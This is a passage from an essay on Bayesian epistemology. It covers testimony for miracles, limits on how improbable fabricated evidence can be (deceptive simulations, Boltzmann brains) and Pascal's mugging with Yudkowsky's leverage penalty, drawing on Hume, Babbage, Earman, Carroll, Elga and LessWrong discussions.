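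In *On Hume's Argument against Miracles* (1838), Babbage, the mathematician who designed early mechanical computers, used this effect to answer Hume. He accepts Hume's maxim that the falsehood of the testimony must be more improbable than the miracle, but argues that testimony can meet this standard. Six independent witnesses who are each right 99 times in 100 will all be wrong together one time in a trillion. From past experience alone, Babbage puts the odds against a dead man's return to life at 200 billion to one, so it is five times more improbable that all six witnesses are wrong.

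Babbage does the calculation properly in an appendix. If *m* people have died and none has returned, he takes the probability that the next one will return as 1/(*m* + 2). He sets *m* at a trillion and supposes that each witness tells one falsehood for every ten truths, so that each multiplies the odds by ten. Thirteen such witnesses make the resurrection more probable than not. Babbage's own figure is 25, because he thinks the maxim requires the remaining doubt to be smaller than the original probability of the miracle. With one falsehood for every hundred truths, seven witnesses make the resurrection more probable than not, and thirteen meet Babbage's stricter standard.

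Babbage requires only that witnesses tell the truth more often than not. Earman shows that a weaker condition is enough, namely that each witness is more likely to report the miracle if it happened than if it did not. Someone who would report it 90% of the time if it happened and 60% of the time if it did not is a very unreliable witness, but 69 such witnesses, if independent, would raise the miracle's probability from one in a trillion to more than one half.

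The argument depends on that independence, because the possibility of a shared failure would cap the Bayes factor of the witnesses' combined testimony, however many witnesses there were. Babbage assumes that the witnesses are strangers to one another, and he says in the appendix that nobody had yet collected the facts needed to quantify collusion.

### Earman's criticism and a defence of Hume

Earman first criticizes the maxim itself. Translated into probabilities, its first half requires only that testimony make a miracle more probable than not before anyone believes it, which Hume's opponents never denied. The second half counts the same evidence twice, because it deducts the weaker argument from the stronger one even after the testimony has passed this test. Hume's principle that unusual events weaken testimony holds for the white ball but not for the lottery.

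Earman also separates two claims. For any witness who might lie or make a mistake, some story is too improbable to believe on that witness's word. It does not follow that some story is so improbable that no possible witness could make it credible. In the white ball example, for any finite number of black balls, a witness could be reliable enough to make the report credible. The difference matters for the five-step argument because only the claim about all possible witnesses would support a fabrication floor. Hume came close to asserting that claim in his early editions, where he wrote that testimony for a miracle could never "possibly amount to a Probability". In 1768 he changed this to the historical claim that it never had.

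The earlier paper *Hume versus Price on miracles and prior probabilities* (1987) defends Hume by distinguishing the reliability of a witness from the credibility of his testimony. Reliability is the probability that he reports the event if it happened. Credibility is the probability that the event happened if he reports it, which also depends on how probable the event was beforehand. The paper interprets Hume as an early Bayesian who understood this, and compares the dispute to the modern dispute over the base-rate fallacy, in which people ignore how rare a disease is when they interpret a positive test. Millican (2013), in *Earman on Hume on Miracles*, also defends Hume against what he calls an "abusive and merciless attack".

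The defence succeeds against Price's claim that the prior makes no difference, as his heap of balls shows. But it does not justify a crude floor on the prior, because Bayes' theorem also needs the probability of a false report with this particular content. Hume's maxim gives the right answer about the lottery only if "its falsehood" means a misprint that produces 482,917, rather than any misprint at all.

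In practice Earman is about as sceptical as Hume. He writes that hundreds of millions of people who claimed to have been abducted by aliens would not convince him, although pieces of a flying saucer might. He doubts that the witnesses are independent, since they have seen the same television programmes, or even minimally reliable, but he does not set the prior at zero. Unlike Hume, he treats these doubts as a personal opinion about particular witnesses, which only empirical research could confirm.

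### When something picks out the content in advance

The lottery argument assumes that an error or a lie was no more likely to produce this number than any other wrong one. Price recognized this. He thought people would readily believe that number 1,500 was drawn first in a lottery but would hesitate over number 1, which is equally likely but makes a better story. He also imagined a group of people who bet that a certain number would be drawn first. They would be suspicious if someone who knew about the bet told them it had been, even if he had no money on it, but they would believe a stranger who had never heard of the bet.

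Laplace calculated how much a witness's motive can weaken testimony. Suppose the witness who announces number 79 gains if people believe it was drawn, and when lying would announce it one time in nine instead of one time in 999. The probability of a false report of 79 rises by a factor of 111, and the credence that 79 was drawn falls from 90% to 7.5%.

An improbable observation can be doubtful even when nobody has a motive to deceive. In an exchange on LessWrong, one writer imagined betting that a random number generator would produce a certain 30-digit number, and then seeing that number on the first try. Even if he was sure the generator was working properly, he thought he should conclude that he was hallucinating. Another writer objected that some numbers are more likely to be hallucinated than others, and that betting on a number makes hallucinating it far more likely. The first agreed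 and, with very low confidence, put the daily chance of hallucinating a number at about 10⁻⁷, of hallucinating one given 30-digit number at 10⁻³⁷, and of hallucinating that number after betting on it at 10⁻⁹.

The chance that the generator really produces any given 30-digit number is 10⁻³⁰. On these guesses, the number on the screen is ten million times more likely to be real than hallucinated if the observer has made no bet, but 10²¹ times more likely to be hallucinated than real if he has bet on it. The bet has raised φ by a factor of 10²⁸. A longer number makes a particular hallucination less probable only when the observer has no particular number in mind. Once he has bet on one, its length makes a correct guess less probable but not the hallucination. In reality, he should also consider a broken generator or a prankster who overheard the bet, and both would increase φ further.

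Laplace applied similar reasoning to an argument he attributes to Pascal. Witnesses say that God has promised an infinite number of happy lives to those who obey, so it seems worth obeying even if the witnesses are probably wrong. Laplace compares them to a witness who announces that the highest number in an urn was drawn and stands to gain a lot by saying so. If a lying witness would pick the highest number half the time, the credence in his report is less than 1/(1 + *Nf*/2), where *N* is the size of the urn and *f* is the probability that he lies. If *f* is one in ten, this credence multiplied by *N* is always less than 20, however many lives the witnesses promise. The result depends on treating every possible number of lives as equally probable beforehand, which gives the highest a prior of only 1/*N*.

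### Strong evidence and fishy claims

The lottery also explains why Xu could provide about 24 bits of evidence just by saying his name. Someone who lies about his name can usually choose from many names, so the chance that he would lie and say "Mark Xu" is tiny. The same essay, *Strong Evidence Is Common*, argues that people often get evidence this strong, for example when Wikipedia gives the capital of a country.

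A commenter replied that he would be suspicious if Xu had introduced himself as Lee Kuan Yew, the name of Singapore's first prime minister. That name may be no rarer than Xu's, but a joker is much more likely to choose it. The commenter quoted a distinction by the philosopher William MacAskill between claims that are merely unlikely and claims that are "fishy". Any particular order of a shuffled pack of cards has a probability of about 10⁻⁶⁸, yet a person who deals a random-looking order has no reason to doubt that the pack was shuffled, whereas she would have reason to doubt it if the cards came out in perfect order. Even if she had thought there was only a one-in-a-billion chance that the pack was unshuffled and still in order, this would now be more than 10⁵⁸ times as probable as a shuffle that happened to sort the cards. A claim is fishy when another explanation that is not too improbable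 would make the same evidence likely.

A person's stories can be suspicious together even if none of them is suspicious alone. *Tall Tales and Testimony to the Miraculous* analyses a man named Henry who tells one tall story after another. Each story is about a different event, but they all add to the evidence that Henry is a liar. Suppose there is a 1% chance that he makes things up, and that if he does, there is a 1% chance that he would invent each particular story. If he is honest, there was a 0.1% chance of each story happening to him. The credence that he is telling the truth is then 91% after one story, 50% after two and 9% after three.

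Some statements are weak evidence because a liar would make them as readily as an honest person. The essay *weak evidence is common*, a parody of Xu's, gives the example of someone who answers "no" when asked whether he is evil. His answer provides about one bit of evidence at most, because an evil person would probably say "no" too.

In another reply to Xu, Marcello Herreshoff supposes that one person in a thousand is an identity thief with a perfectly forged driving licence in the name of a random victim. Seeing a licence can then raise the credence that a stranger is Mark Xu from one in a million to 99.9%, but inspecting the licence more closely can't raise it further. Herreshoff concludes that evidence often makes an improbable claim worth taking seriously but much less often makes a plausible claim nearly certain.

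## How small the probability of fabrication can be

Premise 2 is that the fabrication probability has a floor. That floor might come from people who lie or make mistakes, senses and brains that fail, a simulation built to deceive, or brains that form by chance with false memories. The probabilities of these add together, so in practice the most probable one sets the limit. Commenters on *Advancing Certainty*, a LessWrong essay by komponisto, discuss a marble statue that waves. The chance of this happening through the random motion of atoms is absurdly small. One commenter replies that someone who saw it should suspect a prankster, who perhaps sawed the arm off a duplicate and swapped the statues while the telephone distracted her. The chance of such a prank might be one in a million. She needn't consider simulations until she has ruled it out.

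### Human lying and error

D'Agostini guesses that the lowest human lie factor is about one in a million, but allows that it might be one in a hundred million or one in a billion. He adds that in many practical cases, one in a hundred or one in a thousand would already be generous.

Replacing guesses about very small probabilities of fabrication with measurements seems impractical. To show with 95% confidence that a group of witnesses gives false reports less than one time in a million, a researcher would need to check about three million reports and find that every one was true. For one in a billion, she would need about three billion. Even then, the witnesses might lie more often about things she can't check.

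Measuring one witness's probability of fabrication would limit only the confidence that his reports can justify. An agent who distrusts him can ask others, set up a camera, or look for herself, but her own senses and brain still limit how confident she can be.

### Failure of the senses or brain

The man in *Pascal's Muggle* says that no stream of evidence entering a human brain over a century could have a likelihood ratio above 10^(10²⁶) to 1 "at the absurdly most". He assumes that the brain receives a megabit of sensory data per second and that each bit has at least a one-in-a-trillion chance of error.

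With these inputs, a century of about 3.2 × 10⁹ seconds supplies about 3.2 × 10¹⁵ bits. A bit that is wrong one time in a trillion can favour a claim by at most about 10¹² to 1, so all the bits together can favour it by at most roughly 10^(4 × 10¹⁶) to 1. The exponent in the dialogue is more than two billion times larger. His figure is therefore a valid but very loose upper limit.

Even the lower figure is too high, because it is based on the assumption that every bit would have to be wrong if the claim were false. If the agent's senses had instead broken down and delivered pure noise, with each bit equally likely to be 0 or 1, they would produce any particular century of data with a probability of about one in 10^(10¹⁵). The agent also has to allow for how unlikely such a breakdown is, but even a prior of one in a googol has a negligible effect on an exponent this large. The limit therefore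 falls to about 10^(10¹⁵).

The megabit per second is a rough estimate of the visual data left after early processing reduces it from about a hundred megabits. The dialogue assumes the error rate and cites no measurement for it. The earlier figure of one in ten million for the daily chance of hallucinating a number was also a guess. Researchers have measured errors of human judgement, but the rates are far too high to serve as a floor, because if φ were that high, nobody could learn the result of a lottery. For example, a commenter on *Advancing Certainty* mentions experiments in which people who gave a "99% probability" would be surprised 40% of the time.

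A more serious problem than the arithmetic is that both sensory ceilings, 10^(10²⁶) and 10^(4 × 10¹⁶), treat the bits as if each went wrong independently. A minute of burning sky contains about sixty million bits. If each had to go wrong separately, the chance of the whole minute being false would be about one in 10^720,000,000. But a projector or a drug that causes vivid hallucinations can make all the bits misleading at once. The man in the dialogue uses a far smaller number when he judges the sky itself. He would have put the chance of seeing such a thing that day at less than one in a billion, so he takes the sight to favour the stranger's claim by at least a billion to one.

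### A simulation built to deceive

The extreme case of shared failure is a simulation whose operator controls everything the agent sees. This case came up on *Advancing Certainty*, in a discussion of whether enough information could bring the probability of Amanda Knox's guilt arbitrarily close to zero. In 2015, Italy's highest court cleared Knox, an American student, of murdering her housemate.

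One commenter asked whether the probability of fabrication could be as low as one in 3↑↑↑3, a tower of exponents containing more than seven trillion 3s. The commenter could think of no evidence that would make it that low, because the reader might be in a simulation "expressly created for the purpose of deluding you" about the case. That hypothesis is complicated, but not nearly complicated enough to have so small a probability. The reply was that the original claim was a mathematical tautology and did not imply that the universe contained so much information.

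The comment relies on an argument about description length. Under a complexity penalty, each extra bit in a hypothesis's shortest description halves its prior probability. A deceiver could show the agent whatever she would see if a certain claim were true.

1. This hypothesis has a description of some fixed length, say *d* bits. The instruction to show her "whatever she would see" already covers all future evidence, so the description doesn't get longer as evidence accumulates.
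2. The deceiver's prior is therefore about 2⁻ᵈ, however much evidence the agent later receives.
3. If the deceiver copies a world in which the claim is true, any given evidence is as probable in the copy as in the original.
4. No evidence can therefore favour the claim over the deceiver, and the Bayes factor for the claim cannot exceed about 2ᵈ.

Strictly, φ keeps falling as the evidence becomes more detailed, because any exact stream of sensations is improbable whatever produces it. The probability of the same stream if the claim is true falls by the same factor, so the ratio between the two has a floor even though φ does not. D'Agostini's lie factor is also a ratio of this form.

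Nobody knows the value of *d*. Yudkowsky calls a being who runs our world as a simulation a Matrix Lord. He considers the reply that describing one in full might take more than 332 bits, which would put its prior below about 10⁻¹⁰⁰, but he doesn't calculate the length. Elsewhere in the essay he says only that he would put the probability that a random person is a Matrix Lord below 10⁻¹⁸. Both figures are guesses, but even a deceiver this improbable greatly lowers the limit on all possible evidence. If *d* is 332, that limit is about 10¹⁰⁰, which has 101 digits, while the limit from noisy senses has about a quadrillion digits.

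Another commenter objects that a simulation of this kind would not deceive anyone about Knox. People who have always lived inside it have had no contact with any Knox outside, so their beliefs are about the simulated one, who may really be innocent. A further comment compares them to a man who thinks penguins are blind mammals that burrow in the Namib Desert. He probably has true beliefs about golden moles and is wrong only about their name.

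This objection is strongest if the simulation contains a Knox with a life of her own, and weaker if the operator has created only the newspapers and court records. It doesn't help the man in the alley, because the stranger claims that a googolplex of people exist somewhere out of sight, and an operator could set the sky on fire without creating any of those people.

### Boltzmann brains

A Boltzmann brain is a brain that forms through random fluctuations of matter, with false memories, and usually soon falls apart. It is named after Ludwig Boltzmann, a nineteenth-century physicist who suggested that our whole region of space might be a rare fluctuation in a universe otherwise at maximum disorder. Small fluctuations are exponentially more common than large ones, so if chance alone produces observers, lone brains with false memories of a world should vastly outnumber people who live in one.

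*Why Boltzmann Brains Are Bad* (Carroll 2017) estimates how often a working brain would form by chance in the far future. Carroll models the far future as an extremely cold gas and assumes that a working brain needs at least 6 × 10²³ protons and neutrons. About 10⁶⁶ particles of the gas would have to come together to supply enough energy to make them. He puts the chance of this at about e^(−10⁶⁶), or one in 10^(4 × 10⁶⁵), though the 66 in the first figure is meant to be accurate only to within about one.

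This estimate supports the claim in *Pascal's Muggle* that neurons could rearrange themselves to fake any evidence with a probability above one in a googolplex. An existing brain is surely more likely to rearrange itself than a new one is to form in nearly empty space, and even the probability of a new brain forming is far above one in a googolplex.

But how seriously the agent should take the possibility depends mainly on how long the universe lasts, and little on the formation rate. Carroll considers a region about the size of the observable universe. If the universe's total lifetime is close to its current age, the expected number of Boltzmann brains in that region is practically zero. If it lasts for e^(10¹²²) seconds, there will be about e^(10¹²²) of them, compared with at most about 10¹²⁴ ordinary observers. Boltzmann brains therefore either contribute almost nothing to φ or threaten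 to outweigh everything else, with almost no cases in between.

In *Bracketing and Boltzmann Brains*, Elga (2024) says the argument seems to require about as much confidence in being a Boltzmann brain as in living in a universe large enough to produce them. That confidence might not be small, because the standard cosmological model arguably describes such a universe. But the physics is unsettled. Carroll and two colleagues have argued that empty space eventually reaches a state in which nothing changes, so no brains can form. Space might also decay into a different state before any brains have time to form.

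The following table compares the limits from these sources. None of them is a measurement.

| Source of false evidence | Largest Bayes factor it would allow | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| One human witness | 10⁶ to 10⁹ | Guess |
| A deceiver with a 332-bit description | 10¹⁰⁰ | Guess |
| Senses that deliver noise for a century | 10^(10¹⁵) | Calculation from a rough data rate |
| Independent errors in every bit for a century | 10^(4 × 10¹⁶) | Calculation from an assumed error rate |
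| A brain forming by chance in a short-lived universe | 10^(4 × 10⁶⁵) | Estimate from physics |

Only the smallest limit that applies matters, so if the figure for the deceiver is even roughly right, the three below it make no practical difference.

### Whether total deception undermines its own evidence

Someone who concludes from cosmology that she is a Boltzmann brain has undermined her own conclusion. If she is one, the telescopes and textbooks she remembers never existed, and she has no reason to believe the cosmology. Carroll calls theories with this consequence "cognitively unstable", because they cannot be both true and justifiably believed. *Why you do not need to worry about the standard argument* (Rovelli and Wolpert, 2024) similarly argues that physicists infer the laws of nature from records of the past, so an argument that uses those laws to discredit the records contradicts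 itself.

*Bayes Keeps Boltzmann Brains at Bay* (2017) argues that ordinary Bayesian reasoning can rule out such theories without a special principle about instability. This reasoning compares how probable each theory makes the agent's observations. Nearly all randomly formed brains would have jumbled experiences, so having orderly experiences is strong evidence against being such a brain. This is compatible with Carroll's point that, in a long-lived universe, nearly all the brains with *exactly* the agent's experiences would be Boltzmann brains, because given enough time, chance would also produce a vast number of brains with orderly experiences.

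Carroll proposes giving cognitively unstable theories a prior of zero or very close to it. Elga worries that this could have strange consequences. Suppose people set out to build a device that would create huge numbers of deceived simulated minds if anyone started a nuclear war. If they could rule out that so many deceived minds would ever exist, they could conclude that either there would be no nuclear war or something would mysteriously prevent them from building the device. Choosing a prior should not let anyone predict the future in this way.

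Elga also shows that evidence can support a hypothesis that makes the evidence unreliable. He imagines someone who takes a pill and then reads on the bottle that it contains Labelscramble, a drug that makes people hallucinate random text on pill bottles. She knows that the bottle is labelled correctly, and that she either sees it accurately or sees random text. Suppose she would certainly see random text after taking the drug, and would otherwise see it one time in a thousand. Reading "Labelscramble" then multiplies the odds that she took it by a thousand. She can reach this conclusion without trusting what she reads, because the drug makes this experience more probable.

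In real life, she would also consider a mislabelled bottle and many other explanations. She might become confident that something "fishy" was going on without being confident about what it was. Elga thinks the evidence for Boltzmann brains could have the same effect. It might make her confident that she is radically deceived, though not specifically that she is a Boltzmann brain. He considers the first conclusion almost as crazy as the second, and tentatively concludes that appeals to instability do not solve the problem. This matters for φ because φ includes every way of being deceived, so she need not decide which is most likely.

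The self-undermining reply also applies only to doubts that depend on evidence about the world. In the description-length argument, the deceiver's prior comes from the length of its description, before the agent observes anything, so believing in the deceiver would not remove the reason for taking it seriously. Someone who rejects the argument has to reject the complexity penalty or show that the deceiver's description is much longer than it seems.

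### Whether the deceived have the same evidence

Externalists about evidence reject step 3. They hold that an agent's evidence depends on her surroundings and history as well as on how things seem to her. Someone who has seen and handled apples has plenty of evidence about them, while a Boltzmann brain has very little because it has never encountered one. So even if their experiences feel identical, the person has no clear reason to divide her credence between being an ordinary person and being a Boltzmann brain. By the same reasoning, if the evidence is really *seeing* the sky burn, rather than seeming to, its φ for the claim that the sky is burning would be zero.

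Elga cites the philosopher Timothy Williamson for this approach and leaves open whether it is correct. He notes that it may have trouble with Boltzmann "bubbles", small worlds that form by chance and last for some time. People in a long-lived bubble could have handled real apples.

A more general difficulty is that someone who is hallucinating can't tell that her evidence is worse. If she applies the externalist's reasoning, she will wrongly conclude that what she sees must be real. The externalist's reply also justifies confidence only in what an agent perceives. Even if the sky above the alley really is burning and the people in the next street really are screaming, the stranger may be lying about the googolplex of lives, which the man has not seen on any theory of evidence.

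*Realism about the external world* (2026), which calls itself an adversarial collaboration, proposes more radically that it is a category mistake to ask whether "you" are an ordinary observer or a Boltzmann brain. You are a "self state", a body of information that grows as you learn more, and the matter in either one can represent it. On this view, φ should not include a probability of *being* a Boltzmann brain. The man could still ask how likely his next experiences are to fit the stranger's story.

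### A separate floor for each claim

Even if φ is positive for every body of evidence, it may have no floor above zero. A commenter on *Advancing Certainty* points out that the belief that uncertainty exceeds some lower bound is "a belief like any other" and needs its own justification. The description-length argument provides one, but it gives each claim a separate floor. The description of a deceiver who stages evidence for a claim must include the claim, or at least enough of it to stage the evidence. If the claim takes *k* bits to describe and the instruction to fake the evidence takes *c* more, the floor is about 2^−(*k* + *c*). Since *k* can be as large as we like, these floors can be arbitrarily close to zero.

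The five-step argument needs only a floor that holds for a particular claim against all possible evidence, not a universal one. The description-length argument supplies this if its assumptions are right, but premise 4 then becomes harder to defend. Under a complexity penalty alone, the claim's prior odds are about 1:2ᵏ, and the best evidence can multiply them by about 2^(*k* + *c*). The agent can therefore reach odds of about 2ᶜ:1 in favour of the claim, however complicated it is. If *c* is 20, those odds are about a million to one, so she can believe the claim even though she can never completely rule out the deceiver.

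A lie is harder to rule out when it is nearly as easy to describe as the truth. A Matrix Lord who breaks his promises takes few, if any, more bits to describe than one who keeps them, and either could set the sky on fire. A burning sky is therefore strong evidence that the stranger has extraordinary powers, but hardly any evidence that he is honest.

Premise 4 is easiest to defend if the claim's prior probability falls much faster than its description grows. A googolplex takes only a few symbols to write, so a deceiver needs only a short description to stage evidence about a googolplex of lives. But the leverage penalty reduces the prior probability of controlling the fate of those lives to about one in a googolplex.

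## Why enormous stakes make the limit matter

The leverage penalty lowers the prior of a claim in proportion to the number of people it affects. This looks like a mistake, because the importance of a claim is not normally evidence about whether it is true. In the comments on *Pascal's Mugging*, Yudkowsky points out that events do not become less likely by having worse consequences. He gives the example of the first nuclear physicists, who had to calculate whether an atomic bomb could ignite the atmosphere and could not dismiss the possibility just because it would kill so many people.

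But the claim "I can decide the fate of N people" concerns both the stakes and the speaker's position among those people. The larger N is, the less likely any given person is to hold that position, just as a lottery ticket is less likely to win when more tickets are sold.

### Promises that outgrow the complexity penalty

Yudkowsky's original mugger demands five dollars and threatens otherwise to use his powers from outside our simulated world to simulate and kill 3↑↑↑↑3 people. In this notation, 3↑3 is 3³, or 27. Two arrows repeat the exponentiation, so 3↑↑3 is 3²⁷, or 7,625,597,484,987. Three arrows give a tower of exponents with that many 3s, and the fourth arrow repeats the three-arrow operation.

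A complexity penalty gives such a story a low prior, because a full description would have to include the laws of the outer world, its computers and the mugger's reasons for wanting five dollars, and every extra bit halves the prior. But the penalty depends on the length of the description, not the size of what it describes. A very short program can compute 3↑↑↑↑3, so the mugger can add victims with almost no loss of credibility.

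A promise to save N lives is worth less than one life on average only if its probability is below 1/N. Describing a Matrix Lord might take 332 bits, which would make the promise improbable enough if N is a googol. If N is a googolplex, the description would need about 3.3 × 10¹⁰⁰ bits, more than 10²⁰ times the number of atoms in the observable universe. Yet changing "googol" to "googolplex" lengthens the story by only a few bits.

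The rules of probability don't solve the problem on their own, although a commenter on *Pascal's Muggle* hoped they would. The commenter correctly argued that the probabilities of all possible population sizes must add up to 1, so they can't all stay above 1/N as N grows. But some of them can, and a complexity penalty allows this for numbers that are huge but simple. Suppose the possible numbers of lives are 2, 4, 16, 65,536 and so on, each being 2 raised to the power of the one before, with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and so on. These probabilities add up to 1. Multiplying each number by its probability gives 1, 1, 2 and 4,096, and the next product has 19,727 digits. An agent who evaluates an action by adding up these products never reaches a total, even without a mugger.

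The philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2009 dialogue, also called *Pascal's Mugging*, uses much smaller numbers. A mugger who has forgotten his gun asks Pascal for his wallet, which contains ten livres, worth one happy day to him. Pascal puts the probability that the man has magical powers and will keep any promise he makes at one in 10 quadrillion. The mugger promises him 1,000 quadrillion happy days. The expected return is 100 happy days in exchange for one, so Pascal hands over the wallet. He had been having doubts about infinite values, which his own wager relies on, but those doubts don't apply to this offer because every quantity in it is finite.

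Earlier in the dialogue, Pascal is more careful. He thinks there may be one chance in a thousand that the mugger would return ten times the money, but a much smaller chance that he would return 2,000 times as much, since he probably doesn't have that much. Pascal gets into trouble when he assigns one probability to every promise the mugger might make. Baumann (2009) calls this the catch, because the mugger reveals the size of the reward only after Pascal has committed himself.

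If Pascal's credence can vary with the size of the promise, the mugger's success depends on how fast that credence falls as the promise grows. *Notes on Pascal's Mugging* argues that if the credence falls more slowly than the promise grows, the mugger can always succeed by promising more. If it falls in proportion or faster, a larger promise never works where a smaller one failed. The essay favours exact proportion, because an agent whose credence falls faster might accept 2,000 small deals at a penny each but reject a single twenty-dollar deal with the same total reward. This argument is about consistent trading, and it gives Pascal no reason to think that large promises are false more often.

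Yudkowsky considers Bostrom's reward too small to show the real problem, since a complexity penalty of 60 bits would offset it. He thinks a reward can exceed the penalty only if its size is a number built by at least two exponentiations, such as a googolplex.

### One person among N

Hanson made his proposal in a comment on Yudkowsky's original post, where other commenters had suggested giving a low prior to any situation in which a great many people are hurt. Hanson thought it more promising to assume that such situations have "a low correlation with what any random person claims to be able to effect". Yudkowsky at first thought this was another arbitrary penalty, but he changed his mind when another commenter, Michael Vassar, remarked that it was provable. Yudkowsky restated the reason, which is that if so many people exist, they "can't all have sole control over each other's existence".

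*Pascal's Muggle* makes this a counting argument. Suppose that M people exist altogether, that at most ten decisions settle how each person's life goes, and that at most ten people share responsibility for each decision. Each person then has at most 100 deciders, so there are at most 100M pairs of a decider and an affected person. Someone who helps decide the fate of N people appears in N of these pairs, so there can be at most 100M/N such people. A person picked at random therefore has at most a 100/N chance of being one of them. The two limits of ten are there only to allow for some vagueness in "decide", and other small numbers would work as well.

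The count makes it improbable that any particular person controls what happens to a googolplex of people, but not that so many people exist. A commenter asked whether onlookers in the next street, who control nobody's fate, could believe the stranger even though the man in the alley could not. They can't, because the stranger is also one person among a googolplex, and very few people can ever be near someone like him.

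Yudkowsky thinks a prior needs both a leverage penalty and a complexity penalty. With the leverage penalty alone, a promise to save N lives has a probability of about 1/N, so its expected value is about one life whatever N is. Adding up these values over infinitely many possible N still gives an infinite total. A complexity penalty makes the later terms shrink fast enough for the sum to converge. He calls the combination his best current idea and says the problem is wide open.

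Commenters found several gaps in the counting argument. A mugger might threaten to create an enormous factory farm of pigs instead of harming people. If the agent could never have found herself to be a pig, the number of pigs does not make her own position more surprising. The mugger might instead run a googolplex of simulated civilizations one after another and offer to keep one speck of dust out of one person's eye in each. Many people in such a series could each make a tiny difference to a googolplex of others, because the count limits only how many people can decide someone's whole fate. And if there are infinitely many people, all of them could have power over N others. *Notes on Pascal's Mugging* objects that a theory of rationality should not depend on whether cosmologists currently think the universe is infinite. Yudkowsky restricts his argument to finite worlds and suspects that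 infinity itself causes the problem.

### Where the penalty meets the chance of fabrication

A newspaper that misprints one winning number in a thousand can still establish which of a million lottery tickets won, because a misprint is very unlikely to show any particular losing number. A letter telling a man that his ticket won is much weaker evidence. If swindlers send this letter to one ticket-holder in a thousand, about a thousand people receive a false letter and one person receives a true one, so the man's credence should be about 0.1%. Every false letter tells its recipient that he has won, so the number of people deceived grows with the number of tickets.

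Claims about controlling the fate of N people resemble the letter. Suppose N people exist and one of them really is in that position. Suppose also that a fraction φ of them have the same experience falsely, because of a hoax, an error or a hallucination. There are then about Nφ false cases and one real one, so for someone who has the experience,

credence in being the real case ≤ 1/(1 + Nφ)

The formula gives an upper limit because there may be no real case, and even if there is one, the person in that position might not have had this experience.

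The same result follows from the cap on evidence. The leverage penalty sets the prior odds at about 1:N, and the evidence can multiply them by at most 1/φ, which brings them to 1:Nφ. "I can save N people" loses a factor of N from its prior, while "someone is faking this" loses nothing, since a stranger can say "googolplex" as easily as "ten" and set the same sky on fire in either case. Some values are:

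| People affected (N) | Credence if φ = 10⁻⁶ | Credence if φ = 10⁻⁹ | Credence if φ = 10⁻¹² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁶ | 50% | 99.9% | 99.9999% |
| 10¹⁰ | 0.01% | 9% | 99% |
| 10¹² | 0.0001% | 0.1% | 50% |
| 10¹⁵ | 0.0000001% | 0.0001% | 0.1% |

If φ is one in a trillion, an agent can be 99% confident that she controls the fate of ten billion people, which is more than are alive today. With the same evidence, her credence that she controls the fate of a quadrillion people is only 0.1%. Her credence is 50% when the number of people, N, equals 1/φ, which here is a trillion.

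A commenter on *Pascal's Muggle* imagines a planet of 3↑↑↑3 people where a woman named Catherine wins a lottery and an official asks for her identity card. Pranksters dressed as officials are also stealing cards, though they visit only one person in 3↑↑3, or about one in 7.6 trillion. The planet has so many people that the pranksters' victims still vastly outnumber the single winner, so Catherine should keep her card.

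This version of the argument requires only that faking the evidence does not get harder in proportion to N. If the 332-bit deceiver limits all evidence to a Bayes factor of about 10¹⁰⁰, an agent can still become confident that she affects 10⁸⁰ people. She could reach only even odds that she affects a googol people, and her probability of affecting a googolplex would remain close to zero.

The formula assumes indifference, meaning that an agent should consider herself equally likely to be any of the people who have this experience. This seems reasonable because she can't tell from the inside which of them she is, although an externalist about evidence would deny that the deceived people share her evidence.

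The formula also assumes that φ is the rate among all N people. A mugger can dispute this by saying that the people he simulates all know they are powerless, so none of them has an experience like this one. Yudkowsky replies that nearly everyone in such a world would still be powerless. An agent who thinks of herself as a random inhabitant would have had only one chance in N of finding herself in the alley, which counts heavily against the mugger's story.

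This reply requires a stronger indifference assumption, because she must now count herself among people whose experiences are nothing like hers. It also fails under a rival rule, the self-indication assumption, which makes a world more probable in proportion to the number of people in it. Under that rule, the probability of the mugger's world is multiplied by N for its population and divided by N for her unusual place in it, so the penalty disappears. If the mugger merely says that N people exist, the original formula holds under either rule.

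### The physicist who rejects a good theory

In *Pascal's Muggle*, the man remains unpersuaded after seeing the sky burn. The stranger offers to rearrange the planets and wait for observatories to confirm it, or to explain the physics of his own universe and let the man examine the program that contains the googolplex of people. The man refuses these offers too, and the stranger vanishes with the button that would have saved those people.

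The man has some excuse for his disbelief, since anyone who can open the sky could also lie to him about what is behind it. In the second half of the story, there is no one to suspect of lying. The man is a physicist, and a few days later a colleague brings him a set of simple equations that explain dark energy and exactly fit the petabytes of data that telescopes have collected. He is excited until he works out that, if the equations are correct, humanity's descendants could use dark energy to run computations and create about a googolplex of people. Those people will never exist if the present generation destroys itself. The equations therefore imply that people now on Earth can affect a googolplex of others. The prior probability of that is about one in a googolplex, so he tells her that the equations must be wrong.

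She suggests that her actions might happen to balance out so exactly that they have no effect on whether those people ever live. He answers that only about a hundred billion people will have lived before humanity's future is settled, so her share of the influence can hardly be less than one in ten trillion. A googolplex divided by ten trillion is still, for practical purposes, a googolplex.

The story shows how strange the penalty can be, but the physicist also gives up the wrong belief. The penalty applies to three claims taken together: that the equations are true, that humanity might go on to create a googolplex of people, and that he is one of the early humans on whom this depends. The first claim is by far the best supported. He could keep it and conclude that something will prevent those people from existing, or that he is one of the later people, living in a simulation of the past.

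These conclusions are hardly more comfortable. The first resembles the Doomsday Argument, associated with Brandon Carter, which infers that humanity probably won't last long because it would otherwise be surprising to find oneself among the earliest people. A commenter on Yudkowsky's original post objected that anyone who builds Hanson's idea into her priors has to accept this argument too. Under either conclusion, the physicist would be settling a large question about the world by counting people. A further question is whether any prior may be so small that good data cannot overcome it.

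### The 226 bits needed to be an early human

*Notes on Pascal's Mugging* raises a similar worry about global warming. If the prior probability of affecting X people is 1/X, humanity should start out believing that it has less than one chance in hundreds of billions of doing anything about global warming, because so many future people would benefit. Evidence can raise that probability, and Yudkowsky calculates how much evidence an even larger claim would need.

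He supposes that the galaxies within humanity's reach contain about 10⁸⁰ atoms, and that a successful civilization could turn them into about 10⁸⁰ centuries of life. The second figure is deliberately rough, since he copies it from the first. About a hundred billion (10¹¹) humans have lived so far, each for a century at most. The prior probability that these 10¹¹ people share responsibility for the fate of 10⁸⁰ lives, allowing ten such decisions for each life, is about 10¹¹ × 10/10⁸⁰, or 10⁻⁶⁸.

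A person needs an experience that is 10⁶⁸ times more probable if she is an early human than if she is anyone else. That is 226 bits, and her eyes supply about a megabit per second. If things are as they seem, looking around an ordinary room is enough, since only about 10¹¹ of the 10⁸⁰ life-centuries contain anything like it, which gives a Bayes factor of about 10⁶⁹.

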